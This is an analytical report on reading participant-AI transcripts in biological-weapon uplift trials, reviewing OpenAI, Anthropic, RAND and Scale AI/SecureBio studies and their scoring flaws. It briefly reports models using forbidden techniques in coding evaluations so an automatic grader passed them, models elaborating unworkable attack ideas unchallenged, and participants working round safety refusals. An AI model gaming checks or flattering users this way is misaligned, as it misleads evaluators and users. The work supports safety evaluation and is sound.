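# Coding AI interaction transcripts for attack-strategy plausibility

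## What is an uplift study, and why read what participants asked the AI?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures whether people perform a task better with access to an AI model than without it. In AI safety, the task is usually one that a malicious actor would face, such as planning a biological or cyber attack, and vetted participants carry it out under supervision. The study produces a score, along with a transcript of the messages between participants and the AI. Researchers can read these exchanges and label each piece by the kind of work it contains, which social scientists call "coding". Some of the work is planning that a real attacker would also have to do, some is effort that leads nowhere, and some is progress that depends on the artificial conditions of the exercise.

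In this report, "uplift" means the improvement in performance that access to an AI model gives over a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. A study may find that the improvement is zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, but the term remains in use.

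### The parts of an uplift study

Researchers start from a threat model, a description of the attacker's aims, skills, resources and constraints. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot trial, recommends basing the definition of uplift on an explicit risk model of this kind. Advice that would greatly help a lone undergraduate may be useless to a state laboratory, so researchers need to specify the attacker before they can decide which kinds of help to count.

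The researchers then recruit people whose skills resemble the attacker's and randomly assign them to arms, the groups that the trial compares. The treatment arm can use the AI and the internet, while the control arm can use only the internet. Both arms do the same task, often writing a plan or protocol, and expert graders mark the results against a rubric to produce an outcome score. The uplift is the difference between the arms' average scores, or the ratio between them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that uplift trials measure the joint performance of humans and AI.

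It is hard to keep AI out of the internet-only arm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists the ways it can get in. Search engines now have AI built in, websites carry AI-written text, and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home after hours. Any of these would raise the control arm's scores and make the uplift look smaller than it is.

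### OpenAI's study of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early and fairly large uplift study. The company recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet; the other half also had GPT-4. Each participant worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and rubrics, and its graders did not know which answers came from people with access to the model.

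On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone, without the correction. With about 25 people in each arm of each cohort, the study could detect only very large effects, so its results are equally weak evidence for and against uplift.

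The experts and students differed in both expertise and model version, so the scores don't show how much either contributed to the gap between the groups. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version, and OpenAI observed that they spent a "non-trivial amount of time" trying to get round its safety mechanisms. The gain in completeness is also hard to interpret. Language models write at length, whereas someone reading web pages may find a detail, judge it important and still not write it down. OpenAI raised the possibility that the higher marks reflect how much people recorded.

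These doubts came partly from the records of what participants did. OpenAI saved the queries and examined a sample of ten responses with model conversations from each cohort. Experts asked more detailed questions than students. Across the whole study, a small fraction of people in the model arm never used the model, and others never opened a website. The company also tried to count refusals, but the counts depended a good deal on the method. A simple text search flagged 30 student conversations and 3 expert ones, while a GPT-4 classifier flagged 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. The units differ, and both counts include some technical errors, but the gap between the cohorts was roughly tenfold with the text search and less than twofold with the classifier.

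### Anthropic's trials of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic publishes similar trials in its system cards, the long documents that accompany a model's release. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic's threat model was a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the treatment groups used models without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant made critical failures. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the limit for acceptable risk, but it judged the result too close to that limit to rule out the danger, and released the model with stricter protections.

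Trials with experts are a harder test of the model, because the participants already know much of what a novice would need to ask. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card (November 2025) describes a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Participants with the model averaged 0.668 on the rubric, 1.97 times the score of the internet-only group, and their protocols contained an average of 5.8 of 18 possible critical failures. These results fell just short of both warning levels Anthropic had registered in advance, which were an uplift above 2 times and fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

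The uplift ratios of 1.97 in this trial and 1.82 in the earlier trial of Opus 4 come from the same task but different time limits. Participants had four days in this trial and two in the earlier one, and the control group did better with the extra time. Dividing the reported scores by the reported ratios gives control averages of about 0.34 with four days and 0.27 with two. The deadline therefore affects the uplift ratio, because it changes how well people do without AI. Anthropic correctly compared each treatment group with its own control, but comparing the two ratios still means comparing two models under different conditions.

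By April 2026 the trial had a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, and failing any one of them would make the whole procedure fail. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an average of 4.3 critical failures among 12 biologists who used that model and 6.6 among 10 who used the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better than those of an internet-only group of six. None was complete, and the best had two critical failures.

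In a companion trial in the same card, ten PhD-level biologists were asked to write a full catastrophic scenario. Graders rated no plan as both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They also noticed that in several cases the participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without challenging the premise, which a total score would not have shown.

Anthropic changed the format again in later trials. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, it put three-person teams on the biological scenario, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. It ran a separate chemical trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Comparisons this small are fragile because one unusually able chemist among the three could shift the baseline. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic reported human-run results from red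 teaming, in which people probe the model for dangerous help, and from a tabletop exercise. It reported no internet-only arm, so these results are expert judgements of uplift rather than measured differences like those from the earlier trials.

All of this evidence is limited to written work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls text-based trials imperfect proxies, because a real attempt also depends on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

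### What a score leaves open

Suppose two participants each earn 60 marks out of 100 for an attack plan. The first works out how an attacker with the stated budget and skills would get through [STEP], finds that the obvious way is beyond those means, and revises the plan. The second notices that the instructions promise every team [RESOURCE] on request and builds the plan around it, though nobody outside the exercise would hand it out. Graders who see only the finished plans may give both the same mark, even though only the first participant's work would carry over to the real world. If the AI mainly helped people do what the second participant did, the study has measured skill at the exercise rather than at planning a real attack.

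Almost the same thing has happened in tests of models working alone. Anthropic's coding evaluations used to include two versions of a speed-optimisation task that forbade certain techniques. Recent models used them anyway, and the automatic grader accepted the results, so the scores reflected a mixture of ability and tendency to ignore instructions. Anthropic stopped treating those versions as reliable. Somebody had to look at how the models had earned their scores to find the problem, because the totals alone would not have revealed it.

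A rubric can also reject valid answers and accept invalid ones. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that the scoring of an automated biological design test might exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work. On a long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small sub-steps for which the rubric gives marks, rather than to a real loss of capability. Both tests were of models without human participants, but graders in human trials also use detailed rubrics, and a participant who copies out a long AI answer may collect marks that an equally competent participant misses by writing a shorter one.

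A null result is just as hard to interpret. The study measures only the net effect, which is the average number of points participants gain from useful exchanges with the AI minus the average number they lose because it misled them or used up their time. This is zero if the model neither helps nor hinders, but also if its good advice adds two points and the time it wastes loses two. The second case is more worrying, since a later model with fewer errors, or a user better at spotting them, would keep the gain and avoid the loss.

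Some evidence suggests that *l* is not negligible. Students lost time struggling with GPT-4's safeguards, but OpenAI did not report how much, so we can't tell whether this loss masked a larger gain. The unworkable ideas that Mythos Preview elaborated are another example. The red teaming of Mythos 5.1 suggests that *l* depends on the user. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

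### Response-process evidence

Test designers faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did. A pupil can get the same mark on a reading test by reading the passage or by guessing from the wording of the questions. The profession's main reference work is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to *Testing Standards*, from the National Council on Measurement in Education, the council publishes it jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association. Under the 2014 edition, a test is valid for a given use to the extent that evidence supports the intended interpretation of its scores. Sireci and Padilla describe five sources of evidence that testers use to build such a validity argument: test content, response processes, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences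 of testing.

Response-process evidence is evidence on whether test takers reached their answers by the process the test is meant to measure. In *Response Processes Validity Evidence*, Hubley asks, among other things, what respondents are thinking and doing as they respond, and whether they interpret the items as intended. In an uplift study, the corresponding questions are whether participants understood the scenario as the threat model describes it, whether they earned their marks through steps an attacker could also take, and whether the AI's advice helped when they followed it.

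A developer wants to draw roughly this conclusion from a trial: the treatment arm scored higher (or no higher) than the control arm, so the model would (or would not) make a real attacker more capable. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that participants earned their marks with work that would count outside the exercise. Their exchanges with the AI are direct evidence about that assumption. The exchanges are of little use for checking some of the others, such as whether a good written plan predicts success in a laboratory, which depends on how scores relate to other variables.

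The older field supports only limited confidence. Zumbo, Maddox and Care report that assessment researchers have no consensus on what response-process data are or consist of. A stored chat is also an incomplete record of a process, because it leaves out what the participant thought, read elsewhere or decided to ignore. Even so, the laboratory pilot mentioned above gives some reason for optimism. Its researchers were surprised by how much they learned from watching volunteers use the AI, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* treats such observations as a primary outcome of the study.

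### The vocabulary of coding

Others can check what researchers learn from watching and reading only if the researchers do both systematically. The basic record is the transcript, the stored file of a participant's messages to the AI and its replies. Researchers divide the transcript or work record into segments, such as a single message or every exchange about one problem. A coder gives each segment one set of codes, which are labels with set definitions. The codebook lists and defines the codes, with examples and rules on what to include and exclude, so that two people who read the same segment have a fair chance of labelling it the same way.

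Judging whether an attack strategy is plausible relies mainly on three codes. Realistic planning is work that could advance the plan and that the attacker in the threat model would also need to do outside the exercise. A dead end is work that the participant pursued in earnest but that could not advance the plan. A scenario-specific shortcut is a step that makes progress or earns credit only because of a feature of the exercise that doesn't exist outside it, as when one participant built a plan around the promised [RESOURCE].

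## How did RAND use chat logs to explain its attack-plan scores?

In January 2024 RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published an uplift study in which researchers went back to the participants' conversations with the AI to explain the scores. The study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), tested models available in summer 2023 and concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond their capabilities. That finding is now dated, and a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argues that newer models do raise the risk. The older study is still useful here because it gives enough detail to check its explanations against its scores.

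### The teams and their scenarios

Forty-five researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, played malicious actors in teams of three. Gryphon also wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an operational plan for a biological attack.

The main comparison had twelve teams, three for each of four scenarios. RAND wrote the scenarios about a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies, and a private military company. Each set out the attacker's aims, the location, the targeted population, and the available resources. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a large language model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and another model, LLM B. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience,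 and someone with language model experience.

RAND did not name the two models, so that readers would not judge a particular product by isolated examples. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as a test of GPT-4, but nothing in RAND's report supports that.

Three extra teams, all with access to a model, worked on Scenario 3. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added this third team after noticing that the main teams were struggling to get useful help from the AI. None of the extra teams had an internet-only counterpart with similar skills, so their scores can't show how much the AI helped them.

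### How the adjudicators scored the plans

Eight adjudicators, four with expertise in biology and four in security, graded the plans' feasibility in their own field on a 9-point scale. Scores of 1 to 3 meant that a plan was "untenable", 4 to 6 that it was "problematic" and 7 to 9 that it was "satisfactory". A 1 meant the plan had catastrophic flaws, and a 9 meant it was flawless.

Feasibility meant that a plan could be carried out with the resources the scenario stated or implied. This rule is sensible for comparing teams given the same scenario, but it allows scenario-specific shortcuts.

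The adjudicators scored the plans using a Delphi method, a structured way to pool expert judgement over several rounds. They first scored each plan on their own, then met for two days. The person who had given a plan the lowest score explained why, the person who had given the highest replied, and the others added anything the two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score. Mouton and colleagues report that the adjudicators broadly agreed on most plans from the start and that discussion changed the scores only modestly.

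RAND combined the two feasibility scores into a viability score, the study's main outcome score, by taking their geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The team with LLM A in Scenario 3 scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. The geometric mean of these scores, the square root of their product (5.625), is 2.37, while an ordinary average would be 2.88. The geometric mean penalises imbalance, so good logistics can't make up for very weak biology. This suits a task where an attack fails if either half fails.

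One viability score in RAND's table doesn't follow the formula. The table lists an extra team at 1.25, but the team's feasibility scores of 3.00 and 1.25 give 1.94. The team ranks last of the fifteen with either score, and the error doesn't affect the main comparison.

### The result

The twelve main teams received these viability scores:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
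|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points less than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range.

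With four internet-only plans and eight AI-assisted ones, the study could detect a difference of about one point or more, so it could easily have missed a model that improved plans by half a point. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22.

The viability scores also combine differences in opposite directions. Teams with LLM A scored 0.50 points lower than internet-only teams on biology and 0.88 points higher on operations. Neither difference was statistically significant.

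Walsh (2024), in a critique of the RAND and OpenAI studies, objected that plans with similarly poor scores may have failed for different reasons, and suggested that comparing their content systematically could help in designing countermeasures. RAND had made much the same point about its own scale, noting that two plans might both score 4.00 for biology because of unrelated flaws, and had suggested dividing the criteria more finely. Gupta and colleagues later did this in a study at Amazon, where reviewers who did not know which group had written a plan rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage separately. These ratings show which stage of a plan is weak, but not how the participants arrived at it.

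### What RAND found in the logs

RAND used the chat logs to check its conclusions, look for the mechanisms behind them and find worrying outputs. Much of its explanation comes from combining the logs with its interviews of the teams.

Mouton and colleagues thought that refusals probably explained why the teams using LLM A scored about the same as the internet-only teams. The model declined many detailed questions, particularly about biology, and its users went back to the web. The team in Scenario 3 said that it had "defaulted to using Google instead".

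Some of the scores are consistent with refusals having held back the LLM A teams. Their average was close to that of the internet-only teams, and they did worse on biology, where they complained most about refusals. But the gaps within scenarios were large, ranging from 1.20 points below the internet-only team in Scenario 3 to 1.23 points above it in Scenario 4. When teams differ this much, their averages can be close by luck, whether or not the model refused anything. The team in Scenario 2 told RAND that it had more success with the internet than with the model, and it wrote the best of the twelve plans.

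The refusals also weaken RAND's main conclusion that attack planning lay beyond the models' capabilities. A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards, and a model may refuse a question it could answer. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine models without guardrails. For LLM A, the results support only the narrower claim that the model gave these teams little help with its safeguards in place.

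LLM B was more willing to discuss the subject, but the teams using it scored lowest on average. Mouton and colleagues suggest that these teams may have accepted wrong answers without checking them or lost time checking. The teams also lost time getting past safeguards and collecting useful answers in small pieces.

The interviews give some support to the idea that unchecked errors lowered scores. In Scenario 1, the team with LLM B said it had succeeded in getting the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the twelve. The evidence that the model lowered scores by slowing teams down is weaker. In Scenario 4, the team with LLM B said that the model may have slowed it down and that the benefit might be nil after allowing for verification. Yet that team scored 3.37 and was the only LLM B team to beat its internet-only counterpart. Four teams are too few to settle the matter,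 and RAND says its data were insufficient. A better test would trace each wrong answer from the chat into the plan and record whether anyone had checked it.

RAND also observed that some teams tried to keep the model involved throughout, but most went back to giving it separate tasks and doing the rest themselves. Much of the planning therefore took place outside the chat and was not in the logs.

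The timing of the analysis is another reason for caution, because Mouton and colleagues looked for explanations after they knew that the scores showed no significant difference. Someone who already knows that a team did badly will find a refusal or wasted time in almost any long conversation, and may not look as hard for the same problems in the logs of a team that did well. The refusals are a partial exception, because RAND noticed the teams' difficulties while the exercise was still running.

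Neither the report nor its notes describes a codebook for reading the logs. Mouton and colleagues do not report how many refusals each team received or whether two readers would have interpreted the same conversation the same way. Eight graders scored the plans using a defined scale and a two-day meeting, but the explanations for the scores rest on an informal reading of the logs and are best treated as hypotheses for a later study to test.

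### The team with the highest score

The extra team of language-model specialists scored 5.50 for biology and 5.00 for operations, which gave it a viability of 5.24, the highest of all fifteen. After examining the logs and talking to the team, RAND attributed the biology score mainly to careful reading of published research and found that the team had not relied on the model for the central tactics of its plan. RAND concluded that the team had not scored highest simply because its members were better at getting answers out of the AI.

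This is probably the most valuable use of the logs in the study, since the scores alone would have suggested the wrong explanation. The logs can show that an idea did not come from the model, but they don't cover the team's reading, so the credit given to the literature must depend largely on what the team told RAND. The other teams also had web access, and it is unclear why this one benefited so much more from it.

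The score also needs an adjustment. The team started and finished late, so only two biology experts and two operations experts graded its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion. For the other plans, that discussion was associated with an average drop of more than 0.50 points. If both of this team's feasibility scores had fallen by 0.50, its viability would have been √(5.00 × 4.50), or 4.74. That is below the LLM A team's 5.11 in Scenario 2 but well above the 3.57 of the internet-only team in this team's own scenario. The team may have done very well, but its first-place score is not directly comparable with the others. Walsh repeats the high score without mentioning that the experts skipped the formal discussion.

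Mouton and colleagues concluded from the extra teams that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model. The main results are consistent with this. Scores within the internet-only arm ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a far wider spread than the 0.22-point difference between the arms, although some of that spread reflects differences in scenario difficulty.

### Three episodes that are hard to label

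RAND did not sort the teams' work into realistic planning, dead ends and scenario-specific shortcuts. Three episodes in its report show the problems that anyone doing so would face.

In Scenario 2, the team with LLM A avoided some of the harder biology by outsourcing [STEP] and put the time it saved into operations. It scored 5.50 for biology, slightly below the internet-only team's 5.75, and 4.75 for operations, against 3.25. RAND described the move as thoughtful. Real groups do buy in skills they lack, so this may be realistic. But if the team invented a supplier that a real attacker could not have found, it scored well because of a gap in the exercise. The adjudicators evidently accepted the arrangement, but RAND does not explain what they assumed about the supplier. A coder would need to know what the scenario allowed and whether the team had tried to check that such help was available.

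The LLM A team in Scenario 3 had the lowest biology score of all fifteen teams, 1.25, but its operations score of 4.50 was among the best. It gave few biological details, and the adjudicators judged those to be confusing or wrong. Its operational work may have been competent taken by itself, but the team had based it on false technical assumptions. A coder would call that work realistic if the code applies to the step alone, but a dead end if it applies to the whole plan.

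Mouton and colleagues also give two accounts of how this happened. When discussing biology, they suggest that the team may have scored badly because it concentrated on operations, but when discussing operations, they write that the weak biology caused that focus. The order of events and the source of the false assumptions both matter for judging the AI's part in the failure. The report does not trace the assumptions to the model, the web or the team. Dated excerpts from the logs could have helped clarify both the order and the source.

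In the third episode, the internet-only team in Scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, which no other team did. The team scored 2.99, and RAND suspected that it had underperformed. Disputing the premise does nothing to advance an attack, but a real group might also conclude that its aim was unattainable and choose another. Some other teams with similar doubts pursued lesser aims, which made their plans harder to compare.

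This team affected the result considerably because the internet-only arm had only four teams. Without Scenario 4, the internet-only average rises to 3.70 and the average with a model falls to about 3.14, so the deficit for teams with a model grows from 0.22 points to nearly 0.6. There is no good reason to drop the scenario after the fact, but the calculation shows how much the result can depend on whether a team accepted the terms of the exercise. A study that coded only conversations with the AI would have missed the episode, since this team had no AI to talk to.

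### "Unfortunate outputs"

RAND also reviewed all the logs for dangerous answers. It called an output "unfortunate" if it was potentially problematic or contained inappropriate material, and "harmful" if it could substantially increase the risk posed by a malicious actor. Mouton and colleagues describe four of what they considered the more problematic unfortunate outputs and report no harmful ones. They compared the outputs with information already on the internet and found that the outputs generally mirrored it.

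That comparison shows whether the model revealed something new, but it takes less account of effort. One LLM A team said the model "just saves time", and saving time can be a form of uplift even when every fact is public, particularly for people with limited hours.

The label also applies to the model's answer regardless of how the team used it. A team may ignore an alarming answer and use a dull one about [STEP] to repair the weakest part of its plan. One of the four unfortunate outputs appeared to contain a technical error. A safety reviewer would have reason to flag that output, but following its advice could have made a team's plan worse.

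## What did the Scale AI and SecureBio study code?

RAND used chat logs to explain its scores but published no codebook for reading them. Two years later, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, produced an uplift study that included a codebook, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the codebook to describe how people work with AI on biology problems, but they applied it to what participants wrote about their work and did not code their conversations with the AI.

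### The trial and its main result

The 57 participants were novices with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came mostly from non-scientific fields such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, they answered many questions, alternating between having access to AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each to one arm, and most did a single longer task.

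Participants worked through eight sets of tasks on a computer, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting to a virology design problem that took up to 13 hours. No participant wrote an attack plan. Participants in the treatment arm could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The main result is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

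odds = p / (1 − p)

Zhang and colleagues call the treatment arm 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, not of the accuracies. Novices without AI were right about 5 per cent of the time, so their odds were 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or about 18 per cent accuracy, and the paper reports "over 17%". Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large uplift.

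The treatment arm did better than the control arm on seven of the eight task sets. On three of the four sets with expert scores, it also beat experts who had only the internet. But models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The researchers coded participants' writing partly to find out why AI helped the novices so much, and why they still often did worse than the models alone.

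### What is in the codebook

The codebook has 21 yes-or-no codes in four groups. Seven codes cover interaction with the AI, such as asking for a direct answer or for an explanation. Five cover research and method, four cover planning and the quality of the work, and five cover feelings such as confidence and frustration. The study also has seven numeric measures: word count, number of sources, use of step-by-step lists, density of connecting words, density of technical terms, clarity, and similarity between texts within an arm.

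The entry for "Verification of LLM output" is typical, and in paraphrase it runs as follows:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | The participant states outright that they checked information from a model before relying on it |
| Example that qualifies | Comparing a figure from the model with a supplier's datasheet |
| What to exclude | Doubts that led to no action, and citations unconnected with checking the AI |

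The exclusion rule is useful because people often write that they were unsure about an answer, which a careless coder might count as checking. But the code applies only when participants mention a check, so it excludes even thorough checking that they didn't write about. A single superficial check is enough to receive the code if the participant mentions it, whether or not the check caught anything.

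None of the codes measured whether an attack strategy was plausible. "Proposal planning" applies to any forward-looking plan with concrete next steps, whether or not the plan could work. "Major error correction" requires some judgement of substance, since the coder must decide whether a mistake would have changed the outcome. But that outcome is a good answer to a biology problem, and the tasks describe no attacker whose aims and means a coder could compare with the answer.

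### Reflections instead of conversations

Zhang and colleagues used AI annotators to code what they call predominantly free-text responses. The samples they print are reflections that participants wrote after finishing a task. These texts averaged only about 41 words in the control arm and 92 in the treatment arm, although some tasks took many hours.

The researchers report coding only what participants wrote themselves, though they could also have coded most of what participants asked the AI. The study's platform automatically logged every query to the models except those to Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. Participants used that tool in 37.5 per cent of treatment tasks and had to upload what it produced.

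The codes show the following kinds of AI use, each counted if it appeared at least once:

| Code | Share of the treatment arm |
|---|---|
| Research with the AI | 93.5% |
| Verification of its output | 83.1% |
| Direct answer request | 80.5% |
| Request for an explanation | 76.6% |
| Help with ideas | 61.0% |
| Doubt about which model was right | 51.9% |

Most novices plausibly looked up facts with the AI and asked it for answers. The verification figure of 83.1 per cent is easier to misread. One mention is enough, so a person who checked a single answer in two months counts the same as one who checked them all. Novices could therefore have copied a great many answers without checking them, even with a figure this high.

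The reflection questions also differed between the arms. Participants with AI had to say what they used it for and describe times when it was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating". The control arm had no such question. In the researchers' model of the codes, frustration was 38.6 percentage points more common in responses from participants with AI. The researchers tentatively took this as a sign that AI does not make tasks feel easier, but a simpler explanation is that they asked only those participants about frustration. Participants with AI also rated the tasks as less difficult, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' interpretation.

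### Did safeguards get in the way?

The study applied the code "Jailbreak difficulty" to participants who reported struggling with refusals or safety filters, who made up 10.4 per cent of the treatment arm. The most quoted result of the coding, that 89.6 per cent had no trouble with the models' safeguards, counts everyone else in that arm. None of the reflection questions mentioned safeguards, so the 89.6 per cent is the share of participants who did not bring up such trouble in their writing.

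In the body of the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe these participants fairly accurately as having given "no indication of difficulty". The other descriptions of this result treat not mentioning difficulty as reporting little or none. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that most participants "reported little difficulty". Scale Labs, in its summary of the study, describes nearly 90 per cent as "indicating no meaningful barriers". A commentary, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), states that nearly 90 per cent of participants reported no difficulty.

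The silence could also mean that the safeguards had no reason to act. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, argues that most of the tasks were too benign to trigger them and that only the long virology problem was really sensitive. That is a slight overstatement, since the researchers note that models also refused on other task sets. But the virology problem does show how much the task matters. When the researchers gave it to four models without human participants, two refused most or all of the prompts. The 89.6 per cent is an average over eight task sets, so it could hide a safeguard that works on the one where it is most needed. This makes it poor support for the paper's conclusion that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" misuse.

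A second code, "LLM refusal", is also confusing. The printed codebook has no entry for it, and the results assign it to 24.7 per cent of the treatment arm and 22.1 per cent of the control arm, although the control arm had no model that could refuse. Some control participants may have broken the rules by using one, but a fifth of them seems too many. The label may instead mark texts that the annotating model refused to code because of their biological content. That would explain why the two rates are so similar, and would mean that the other codes are undercounted in those texts. This is a guess, which a definition of the code would confirm or rule out.

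### Numbers that do not fit together

Zhang and colleagues present these shares as proportions of 57 participants, which can't be right. They assign "Independent research" to 0.985 of the control arm, but a share that rounds to 0.985 requires a group of at least 65. Every share in the control column fits a total of 68, and every share in the treatment column fits a total of 77. These totals add up to 145, while 57 people would give only 67 even if the ten who worked in both arms were counted twice. The researchers may have counted each person once for every task set, which could give totals of about this size, but they don't say so. Without an explanation, "83.1% of participants" is best read as 64 out of 77 units of some kind.

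The modelled results are stranger. Besides the shares, the researchers estimated how much AI access changed the probability that a single response would receive each code. The next table compares the two for the four most common and the six rarest codes in the treatment arm, among those with both kinds of result:

| Code | Control share | Treatment share | Modelled change per response, in points |
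|---|---|---|---|
| Resource listing | 91.2% | 77.9% | +16.1 |
| Independent research | 98.5% | 72.7% | +9.2 |
| Confusion | 91.2% | 70.1% | +12.3 |
| Independent explanation | 92.6% | 64.9% | +2.4 |
| Major error correction | 10.3% | 16.9% | +37.2 |
| Protocol lookup | 35.3% | 13.0% | +40.3 |
| Gratitude | 2.9% | 10.4% | +45.0 |
| Overwhelm | 20.6% | 10.4% | +39.5 |
| Minor error correction | 11.8% | 3.9% | +33.3 |
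| Lossy summary | not given | 2.6% | +39.6 |

If AI access raised the rate of major error correction by 37.2 percentage points, the modelled rate in the treatment arm must be at least 37.2 per cent of responses. But only 13 of the 77 units in that arm (16.9 per cent) ever received the code.

A code's share of responses can differ from its share of units because some people contributed many more responses than others. The ten participants who alternated between arms did about 87 per cent of the tasks, according to the study's allocation figures. If, for example, 13 units had ten responses each, all with the code, and the other 64 had three each, all without it, the code would appear in 130 of 322 responses (40 per cent) but only 13 of 77 units (17 per cent).

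Unequal numbers can also reverse the direction of a difference. If each response has a probability p of receiving a code, the chance that a unit with n responses receives it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 per cent, that chance is 5 per cent for one response and 64 per cent for twenty. An arm whose members wrote more responses would therefore show a higher share even if AI changed nothing. This is a good reason to heed Zhang and colleagues' warning that the shares are descriptive and not meant for comparing the arms.

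Uneven numbers of responses per unit can't plausibly explain everything in the table. Only two units in the treatment arm received "Lossy summary", the code for a summary that drops or distorts important details. An ordinary count would show a rise of 39.6 points only if those two units contained about 40 per cent of the arm's responses. This estimate was not statistically significant, but the estimate for gratitude was, and it is based on eight units.

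The statistical model may have inflated the increases for rare codes. The researchers averaged their estimates so that every task set counted equally, however little data it had. For codes that were always present or always absent in some part of the data, they used ridge regression, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. Their model works in log-odds and gives each arm its own value on each task set. A log-odds of zero is a probability of 50 per cent, so a rare code with little data can end up with an estimated rate far above its real one. If the method raises the treatment arm's estimate more than the control arm's, AI access appears to increase the rate. The table fits this explanation, since the six rarest codes all rose by 33 to 45 points and the four most common rose by much less. The paper does not report which method produced which estimate, so this remains a suspicion.

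It is also unclear which data went into the model. The researchers kept only questions with at least ten responses from at least five people, and only task sets with at least eight such questions. But the allocation figures list only one or two participants per question for the six question sets. The two longer sets had 15 participants per task but too few questions, with three tasks in one and a single six-part task in the other. By those figures, no task set passes the filter. Either the filter worked differently from its description or the allocation figures mean something else.

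These problems affect one of the paper's more interesting conclusions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting errors may explain the uplift better than explanation or gathering information, because major error correction rose significantly while independent explanation and independent research did not. A rise in error correction with AI access wouldn't by itself show that it caused the higher scores, and here the rise itself is in doubt. A table showing the number of responses and the number coded in each arm would resolve most of these problems.

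### How blind were the annotators?

The researchers hid from the AI annotators which arm each text came from. This is good practice, since a coder who expects AI users to be careless may find carelessness in what they write. But hiding the label does little when the arm is clear from the text. A reader can tell the arm in at least 15 of the paper's 16 sample reflections, which consist of one from each arm for each task set. People with AI discuss the models' answers, and people without it often describe how a model would have helped.

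The codes make real blinding even harder, because seven of them concern the use of AI and an annotator has to notice whether the writer had it. "Independent research" excludes any interaction with a model. An annotator who applies that rule to a whole reflection would withhold the code from someone who searched the web for an hour and then asked the AI one question. This rule may explain some of the gap in the code's frequency between the control arm (98.5 per cent) and the treatment arm (72.7 per cent).

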